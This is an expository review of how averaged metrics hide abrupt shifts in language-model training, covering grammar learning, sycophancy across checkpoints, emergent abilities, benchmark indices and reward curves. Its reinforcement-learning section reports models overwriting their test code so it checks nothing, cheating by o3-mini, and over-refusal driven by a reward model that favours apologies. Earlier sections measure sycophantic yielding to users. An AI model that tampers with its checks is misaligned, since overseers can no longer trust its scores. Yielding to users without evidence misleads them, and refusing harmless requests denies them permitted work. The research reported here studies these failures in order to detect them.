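Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested models' answers directly, using the rule that an English verb must agree with its subject even if another noun comes between them. In "the athlete near the bikes knows", the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. Linguists call a noun like "bikes" an attractor because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. A model counts as correct if it gives the right form of the verb a higher probability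 than the wrong one.

The sentences fall into six conditions. The subject is singular or plural, and it has no attractor, a singular one or a plural one. Michaelov and Arnett measured accuracy in each condition for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different seeds for each size.

For the verb "to be", the models at first gave "is" a higher probability than "are" in almost every sentence, so accuracy was high for singular subjects and low for plural ones. Between about step 128 and step 512, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with no attractor or a plural one, and fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural attractor, because the models had begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. After that, accuracy improved in all conditions.

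The average can hide most of this change, as an idealised version of these phases shows. A model that always chooses "is" gets the three singular conditions right and the three plural ones wrong, so it averages 50%. If it then switches to agreeing with the nearest noun, it gets the four conditions right in which that noun has the same number as the subject, and averages 67%. The average rises by 17 points, while accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor falls from 100% to zero. If the test contains only sentences with attractors, the average is 50% before and after, although accuracy has completely reversed in half of the conditions. The real changes were less extreme, and the average over all conditions showed little improvement before steps 256 to 512.

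The models began by choosing "is" because it is the more common word, occurring about 2.1 billion times in their training text, compared with about 0.8 billion for "are". For most other verbs the plural form is more common ("admire" occurs nine times as often as "admires"), and for those the models began with the plural and went through the same phases with singular and plural swapped. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that a model first learns how common each word is, then which words tend to follow the previous word, and only later takes account of longer stretches of text. On this account, the fall in accuracy is a by-product of progress, because following the nearest noun is a better rule than always choosing "is" but fails on particular sentences that the old rule got right.

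With ten seeds, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run, although the details varied between seeds and were less stable in the smaller models. The sharpness of the change is less certain, because accuracy records only which of two forms is more probable, and a gradual shift in the probabilities can reverse many answers at about the same time. The study also covers only one construction in one language, and its authors describe it as exploratory.

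Step 512 comes less than half a percent of the way through training, and these models have several checkpoints before it. If the first checkpoint had been at step 1,000, the study would have missed the phase in which the models always chose "is". Michaelov and Arnett also knew which groups to compare, because linguists had designed the conditions decades earlier to study human errors, whereas most benchmarks have no ready-made groups.

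### The order in which skills appear

Abrupt changes stay hidden in an average only if they happen at different times. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied when larger models acquire whole skills. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its "-ing" form or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. They counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%.

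Skills appeared in a similar order across models. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to letters, word forms, translation and, near the end, multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Combined tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases the combined task appeared before at least one of its parts.

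The agreement depends on how each skill is dated. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached a set fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task, which is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. But under the fixed threshold, all tasks that a model never learned tie for last place in its order, so tasks that are too hard for both models in a pair raise the correlation between them.

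Wang and colleagues found similar stability and variation for single answers in their arithmetic task. They trained the model on two mixes of easy and hard expressions and compared the order in which it learned the same test questions. The two orders had a correlation of 0.87 and differed more among questions that the model learned late.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the accuracy curves of combined tasks without using any test results for those tasks. They recorded the network's internal activity while it solved each task, and predicted a task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. On average, the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method could reduce the number of tests developers have to run. However, the recordings come only from prompts the model answered correctly, so the method can't predict a skill before the model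 has it.

These results show the order in which skills appear, but not whether they appear abruptly. A skill that improved gradually would still have a first checkpoint above 80%. Liu and colleagues state that they did not measure sharpness, and 20 billion tokens is almost ten times as much text as the Pythia models had read when their induction heads appeared.

### From grammar to sycophancy

Pretraining records show that language models learn different things at different times, and that accuracy on particular kinds of sentence can rise or collapse within a few hundred steps while the average moves much less. But the skills studied were carrying digits, choosing verb forms and translating words. None of these studies followed a behaviour that safety evaluators would test for, such as deceiving a user or refusing a harmful request. Such behaviours may develop differently because developers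 shape them largely in the later stages of training, with different data and objectives. A base model, which only continues text, may not refuse or flatter anyone in a way that a test can measure.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) follow a behaviour of this kind through training. Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints of 30 openly available models, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining. In each trial, the model reads a short account of someone's action, such as putting peanuts into cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. They insert a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had already given it. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. They measure yielding by how much more often the model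 abandons the inserted verdict after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

In OLMo-3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, this measure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. The rise came at the start of a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, when the developers added examples of instructions to the training text. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints. Apertus 8B yielded little until fine-tuning, which raised the measure from 10 to 27 points. Because data, objectives and other conditions changed together, Huang and Cai can tell when yielding increased but not which change caused it.

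The jump in OLMo-3 is visible in the average over all 240 moral accounts, but the average hides which accounts a model yields on. During pretraining, these accounts mostly changed from one checkpoint to the next, even in models whose average was already high. They settled only in the later stages of training, and differently for different models. For example, Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model both come from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut account, the opposing opinion raised the probability that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%, but for Meta's model only from 49% to 60%.

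An evaluator looking for a model's weak points should look at its previous training stage rather than at a related model. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which the finished model yielded most. A list made from its preceding checkpoint was 90% correct and one made from another model with the same base was 50% correct, while a random list would be 20% correct.

Even this large collection contains only one run of each training recipe. The study's error margins reflect variation between questions, not between runs, so the study can't show whether OLMo-3's jump would come at the same point, or at all, if the developers retrained the model with a different seed.

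## Capability scores across model sizes and repeated training runs

Like Huang and Cai's collection, most comparisons between models of different sizes include only one run of each kind, because large training runs are expensive. In 2022, plots of such single runs seemed to show abilities appearing suddenly. Later experiments with hundreds of small training runs suggest that chance plays a large part in where these jumps appear.

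### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extending the smaller models' performance curve would not predict such an ability. Accuracy stays near chance until models reach some threshold size, then rises far above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised programming tasks among the abilities that seem to follow this pattern.

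Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sharp rise could come from the way researchers score the answers. In a passage that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, they blame "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics" and say that linear or continuous metrics produce smooth, predictable curves. Exact match is a common all-or-nothing metric, under which an answer counts only if every token in it is right. If an answer has 30 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the exact-match score is p³⁰. Equal steps in p then produce very unequal steps in the score:

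| Accuracy per token | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on 30 tokens | 4% | 11% | 29% | 74% |

Earlier progress would be almost invisible, because an improvement from 50% to 80% accuracy per token would raise the exact-match score only from about zero to 0.1%. The formula exaggerates the effect if errors come in clusters, as when one missed carry makes several digits of a sum wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all 30 tokens right or all of them wrong, the two metrics give the same number.

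The rise from 4% to 74% is not an illusion for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. But the reply undermines the claim that nobody could have predicted it, since a researcher could have tracked the accuracy per token in small models, extended that curve and raised it to the thirtieth power. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* points out that Schaeffer and colleagues do not object to all-or-nothing metrics as such.

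A smooth curve under a continuous metric does not prove that learning was gradual. Accuracy per token is normally an average over many test questions, so it can hide sudden gains on individual questions when those gains happen at different points.

Some jumps also remain after switching to continuous metrics. Du and colleagues, cited in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, found that models acquire certain abilities when their pretraining loss falls below a specific threshold, and that this threshold still appears with continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, while others persist as separate clusters of training runs. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

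### Hundreds of seeds for one task

The evidence for clusters comes mainly from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025). They suspected that both sides had overlooked the effect of the random seed. Each trained model might either have an ability or lack it, and a larger size might only improve the odds of having it.

To measure those odds, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks, using 200 random seeds for each size on one task and 250 on the other. In the first task, the network adds two numbers, with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. In the second, it counts from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. Both tests check whether the network has learned a method that works beyond the lengths it was trained on. They varied the networks' size by adding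 layers (depth) and by adding attention heads to each layer (width). Attention heads are the components that select which earlier tokens the network draws on.

At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that mostly failed the longer problems and another that mostly solved them. The networks in both clusters had trained on the same kind of data with the same settings.

Zhao and colleagues then drew the usual chart of accuracy against size separately for each seed. On the counting task, seed 93 produced a typical emergence curve, with a long flat stretch and then a leap, while seed 205 produced a nearly straight line. These were the most extreme of 250 seeds, but they show that a researcher with one run per size could have reported either result. The seed number itself doesn't explain the shape of either curve. The initial weights that a seed produces in a small network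 have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one, so each curve is in effect a series of separate draws, one for each size.

### Why the mean rises smoothly while the typical result jumps

Suppose a share q of the runs at some size succeed, with average accuracy s, and the rest fail, with average accuracy f. The mean over all runs is

mean = q · s + (1 − q) · f.

If q grows gradually, so does the mean. The most common outcome behaves differently, because it stays in the lower cluster as long as failures predominate and moves to the upper one when successes do. Here is an invented example in which successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero:

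| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean over runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A researcher who trains only one model of each size never sees the third column. With these odds, there is a 54% chance that the four results show one clean jump from 0% to 90%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 39% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeded, which would look like an ability that comes and goes.

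In the addition results, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain width or depth, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues also found that the share of runs exceeding 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both increased gradually, even at the sizes where the most common accuracy jumped.

The exception was the step from two layers to three. No run solved the longer additions with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer. Once the networks had three layers and more than one head per layer, some runs solved them well, and these runs formed a separate cluster with few results between it and the rest. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity that the task requires. Success therefore became possible abruptly, at a size where most runs still failed. A chart with one run per size would probably show the change at too large a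 size. For the same reason, a developer who finds that one small model lacks a dangerous capability can't conclude that every model of that size would lack it.

When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on a counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then recovered. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, meaning that they reached at least 50% accuracy. The average among successful runs rose throughout. For example, if 60% of runs succeed with an average of 80%, and the others score zero, the mean is 48%. If a wider network succeeds in only 40% of runs but averages 90% in those, the mean drops to 36%. Reinforcement learning can also make a single model fail problems it used to solve, but here the change is in how likely independent training runs are to succeed.

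Other researchers have found language-model benchmarks on which scores fall as models get larger, then rise as they get larger still. The counting experiment offers one possible explanation, but nobody has trained large models enough times to check it.

### Whether the clusters are an artefact of the metric

Zhao and colleagues had scored addition by exact match, which left their clusters open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, so they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged these losses over all problems. They did not average the loss within each answer because wrong digits are rare, and one very bad prediction among 40 good ones would barely change the average. The runs still fell into two clusters at the model sizes where exact match had shown two.

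They next looked for the same pattern in real language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have cost too much, so they started from two already trained models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole network on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times with different random values for most settings, but only 20 times for the larger model's various data mixes.

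When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mix, most of the smaller models scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of models scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Once the share exceeded 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. Increasing model size had a similar effect. On the 10% mix, the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored at or above the level of random guessing.

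The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test for two clusters confirmed them for the 10% mix. In some settings the loss also separated groups of weak models that had looked alike by accuracy. One would expect the opposite if all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters. The ordinary training loss, however, formed a single smooth hump across the 80 seeds, so it did not reveal that only some of the runs had produced models that could take the test.

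The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for real training. A model with two randomised layers keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, so the runs differ mainly in whether they relearn how to use it. Most of the split in the 10% mix reflects whether a model learned the answer format, since a model that always picks one of the four options at random would be in the upper cluster. The extra training was also too limited to restore the models' original scores. Full retraining would vary the initial weights of every layer and the order of all the text, which could make the results either more or less scattered. Even the larger model is very small by current standards.

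Another experiment avoids randomised layers but uses artificial English. Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the sentence's main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", so a network that had learned the correct rule scored about 100% and one that had learned the incorrect rule scored about zero.

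Networks with three layers all scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero. A mean of 70% would describe each of the smaller networks fairly well, but none of the larger ones.

The mean over seeds also changes abruptly if the odds of success do, as the grammar experiment shows. The researchers varied the share of the other training sentences whose structure favours the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%.

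### Fully trained language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence from complete training runs. The study used Pythia models of the same five sizes as Michaelov and Arnett, again with ten seeds each. In one test, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned this, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that learned it did so at widely different points in training, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

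Within a run, the probability that the model gave to the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score can't have caused this jump. However, the checkpoints are mostly a thousand steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual within that interval.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had changed. They took the checkpoint from just before the jump and made selected attention heads attend to the same earlier tokens as they would after the jump. With up to 16 heads altered, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance. In a separate artificial task, giving a network the correct attention pattern from the start made it learn smoothly and almost at once. The delay therefore seems to come from finding the right pattern, which takes longer with some seeds than with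 others.

They tested each ability with a single prompt, because models learn to answer different prompts at slightly different moments and averaging over many prompts would blur the change. They report that the findings also hold with several prompts. Still, ten seeds are too few to describe a distribution well, and copying a sequence is far simpler than the reasoning and programming abilities that started the dispute.

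### A composite index and a benchmark that moved abruptly

Developers of the largest models can't repeat their training runs hundreds of times, so outsiders have to judge progress from one release to the next. Single benchmarks are of limited use for this, since the best models soon score near 100% on them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

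score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark and α_b is its slope. All three come from fitting the formula to the whole collection of scores at once. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A benchmark's slope describes how quickly its scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has almost the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same gain takes about 35 points. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best index score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

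The index sets a model's capability to the value that best fits all its scores together, but it can still hide a jump much as a simple mean can. If scores on one benchmark jump while scores on the others rise slowly, the fit can give that benchmark a steep slope or treat the jump as noise, and the index may barely change either way. Epoch AI also notes that scores near 0% or 100% are little help in telling which of two models is better. A benchmark whose scores go from one extreme to the other within a few releases therefore has little time to influence the ranking. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model's score on one of these can be well above its general score.

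But the method does not impose this smoothness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, even though the fit uses no information about dates or computing power. The method is also meant to detect accelerations if they affect enough benchmarks.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the same series, rose much faster than the index. The test consists of 135 small games, or environments, without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

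Those two figures alone suggest a leap, but several models came in between. ARC Prize has published their scores in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and a running table of *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
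| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Most of the rise came between May and September. It was far steeper than the index and the older puzzles would suggest. At 14 points a year, the index gains about nine points in eight months. With the slope of ARC-AGI, that would have raised a score of 0.5% to only about 3%. Even 24 points, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November, would have raised the score to only 44%.

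Part of the steepness comes from the scoring rule, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. The model earns nothing for a game level it doesn't complete. The score for a completed level is the squared ratio of the actions a typical successful person needs to the actions the model took, so a model that takes twice as many gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

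Suppose that five successive models complete one, two, three, four and five levels of such a game, and need 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 times as many actions as a person. Both measures improve in equal steps, but the scores are 0.7%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. ARC Prize's recordings contain real examples of progress that barely raised the score. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth action that objects moved as mirror images. It finished the first level and discovered the new rule of the second, but it never finished that level and scored 0.15%.

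### Jumps in single environments

Results for single games look more abrupt than this example of steady progress. ARC Prize found what it calls a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that understands the rules of a game generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to go through a stage where they could finish games but needed many more actions than people. When Claude Opus 5 came out, it completed five public games that no model had completed before. The Decoder reports that it performed at or above the human level on four of them.

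If scores on single games do jump from near zero to near 100%, the overall score is a staggered average like those described earlier, and it rose over several months because different models solved different games. The published results cannot establish this, because they come from a handful of models made by different companies and released weeks or months apart. Observations this sparse can make a change look like a clean step, as Adolph and colleagues found when they kept only one observation a month from their infants' records.

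A model can also go from failing a game to succeeding at it without any change to the model itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which outside researchers wrote a harness, the software that presents the game to the model and manages its memory. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

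OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a similar effect to the standard setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize later found that a setup of this kind raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% on games that are not public. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed such a setup to score 100%.

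Even within the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers asked for. It scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the highest. A difference between two releases can therefore come from the settings as well as the weights.

To find out whether a model learns individual games abruptly, its developer would have to use the same setup to test many checkpoints from one training run, have each checkpoint play every game several times, and report the results by level. Outsiders can't do this without the checkpoints. One pass through the non-public games at GPT-6 Astra's highest reasoning setting cost about $26,000, so ten passes at each of twenty checkpoints would cost the developer more than $5 million.

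## Reward curves during reinforcement learning

Testing many checkpoints costs a developer extra money, but reinforcement learning produces a mean reward at every step without extra tests. A rising reward curve can mean that the model is getting better at the intended task, or that it is getting high scores on a growing share of its answers without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

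### How developers compute mean reward

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a typical training step. The algorithm picks n prompts, and the language model writes K answers to each. If r_ij is the score of the j-th answer to the i-th prompt, the mean reward for that step is

R̄ = (r₁₁ + r₁₂ + … + r_nK) / (nK).

The weights change according to a different quantity, the advantage of each answer over the other answers to the same prompt. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give the formula for a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

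A_ij = (r_ij − mean score for prompt i) / (standard deviation of scores for prompt i).

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

Suppose the model writes programs that each earn 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all tests. If every program compiles and a share p of the programs for a prompt pass, each passing program has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A single passing program out of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, and the other 15 have −0.26 each. If 8 pass, the advantages are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore has a strong influence on the weights, even if the program passes the tests without solving the problem. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

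Even with small updates of this kind, an exploit can take over abruptly. In an idealised case, one adjustable number z sets the probability h = σ(z) that the model uses the exploit, and all other answers fail. With large groups of answers, the average update to z is proportional to √(h(1 − h)), so h grows at a rate proportional to [h(1 − h)]^(3/2). The exploit then spreads about 127 times faster when it appears in half of the answers than when it appears in 1%. Its share of answers stays near zero for a long time, then rises steeply and levels off.

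The mean reward does not reveal whether this is happening. If every program compiles, a share c of the answers are correct and a share h are successful exploits, then R̄ = 0.5 + 3(c + h). Here are two invented training runs with the same reward curve:

| Mean reward | Run A: correct | Run A: exploits | Run B: correct | Run B: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 0% | 8% | 22% |
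| 2.6 | 70% | 0% | 2% | 68% |

### Sudden and smooth declines in true reward

In experiments, researchers can compare the proxy reward with a true reward, a score for what the designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt compared the two in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine proxy rewards and trained networks of many sizes to maximise them. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. For four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

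In one traffic simulation, a network controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which briefly slowed the other traffic, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping can earn a higher reward. Suppose ten cars slow from 30 to 25 metres per second to let an eleventh in, so the average speed is 25. If the eleventh car instead stays on the ramp and never arrives, the others continue at 30 and the average is 27.3.

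Such failures can occur even when the proxy isn't plainly a bad one. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across simulated episodes in every setting they checked except the highway simulation, and hacking occurred despite the correlation. They concluded that extrapolating trends from smaller models isn't enough to ensure safety.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found smooth curves instead. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its preferences. They then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models and recorded the larger model's score as the true reward.

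They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. They set the true reward at the start to zero. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, it followed

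R(d) = d(α − βd).

With a larger β, the true reward starts to fall sooner. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then held for up to 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

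Gao and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, partly because the two papers plot reward against different quantities. Pan and colleagues mostly compared separately trained networks of different sizes, while Gao and colleagues followed the optimisation of one model at a time. When Pan and colleagues varied training time in the Atari game, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the true reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model for both. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so they had a much better chance of crossing a threshold where behaviour changes abruptly.

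The highway average also depends almost entirely on one decision, whether the controlled cars merge, so a change in that decision moves the average. Gao and colleagues instead averaged over a broad range of written instructions. Their smooth decline could therefore have come from exploits that appeared at different times on different kinds of prompt, but a curve of average scores can't show which answers changed.

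### Three phases on coding problems

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, labelled the answers. They used GRPO to train two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more only if it passed every test. Each of the 200 training steps used 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. In the main experiment, the models could also overwrite the code that tested their programs, though nobody told them to.

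Both models went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** From the very first step, a large share of answers replaced the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests still checked the program and the program didn't pass them.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded.
- **After step 25.** The models went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that checked nothing. Successful exploits dominated the rest of training.

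The step numbers are approximate, but the same sequence appeared with five different seeds for each model.

Reward was low in the first two phases, because neither the failed exploits nor the failed solutions earned the 3 points, and it rose in the third. Someone who saw only the reward curve could conclude that the model had struggled at first and then learned to program. The labels showed that attempts to exploit the tests were common at the start, declined, and then returned in a form that worked. A developer with the labels would have had a warning from the first step, before the exploit earned anything.

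Someone who knew how hard the problems were could have been suspicious of such a high reward. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without access to the test code, it solved 15.2% of new LeetCode problems. At that success rate, the mean reward can't exceed 0.5 + 3 × 0.152 = 0.96 points, whereas a model that nearly always passes the tests by cheating approaches 3.5. But this check requires an estimate of how many problems the model can solve without cheating, and it works less well for stronger models, which could plausibly earn a high reward honestly.

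After training with access to the test code, Phi-4-mini tried to exploit the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. When the test code was protected again, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the versions trained without access. The loss was smaller on other programming benchmarks. Phi-4-mini scored 48.2% on MBPP, about four points below the version trained without access, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed most of the loss.

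### Why the exploit returned

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the exploit because they received so little reward from honest solutions. They first gave the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still reached it. They also capped the number of correct answers per step that could influence the weights at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. In both models, the exploit took over earlier when the cap was lower. The second test is stronger evidence, because easier problems could change the models' behaviour in other ways.

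The formula for the advantage fits this explanation. If only one of 16 answers to a prompt passes, and it does so through an exploit, its advantage is 3.9. If eight correct answers also pass, its advantage falls to 0.88, so training pushes the model less strongly towards the exploit. Wu and Tang also suggest that trying to solve problems taught the models what a passable answer looks like, which helped them find the better exploit. They didn't test that idea, and the models may have found the exploit simply because they wrote a few tests without real checks by chance and received the full reward.

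Their setting is artificial, as they acknowledge, because developers can usually prevent a model from editing its tests. But similar behaviour has occurred in a much more capable model. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), when OpenAI trained o3-mini on coding tasks with a grader that couldn't detect changes to the tests, the share of cheating attempts rose to nearly 80%.

Five seeds are enough to show that a pattern recurs, but not to show how much its timing varies. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs that all used the same scoring formula and trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters. They labelled each of more than 19 million answers as correct, a hack or other, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. For each of eight training recipes with ten runs,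 they repeatedly used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average.

The onset also depended on the training setup. It came earlier when the model wrote more answers per prompt, probably because a rare exploit then had more chances to appear and earn a reward. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator to choose four promising problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. When easy problems came first, the onset was earlier than with many other orders, perhaps because honest solutions became scarce once only hard problems remained. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner.

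The onset marks when hacks became the majority, but not how quickly their share rose. Judging whether the rise was abrupt requires the share of hacks at each step in individual runs.

### A reward model that overvalued apologies

Learned reward models can have unintended flaws that a language model can find during training. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model began to apologise persistently, which inflated its scores, until the training run collapsed. They present the case as an illustration and don't give counts of apologies at each step, so readers can't tell how suddenly the behaviour spread.

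Apologies matter for safety testing because refusals often begin with them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) classifies some examples of reward hacking that begin with "I'm sorry, I cannot" as overly cautious. If a reward model favours such answers, over-refusal can increase while the reward curve rises. Calculating the mean reward separately for harmful and harmless prompts might not reveal this, since the reward model could overvalue apologies in both groups. The developer would also have to record how often the model being trained refuses harmless requests.

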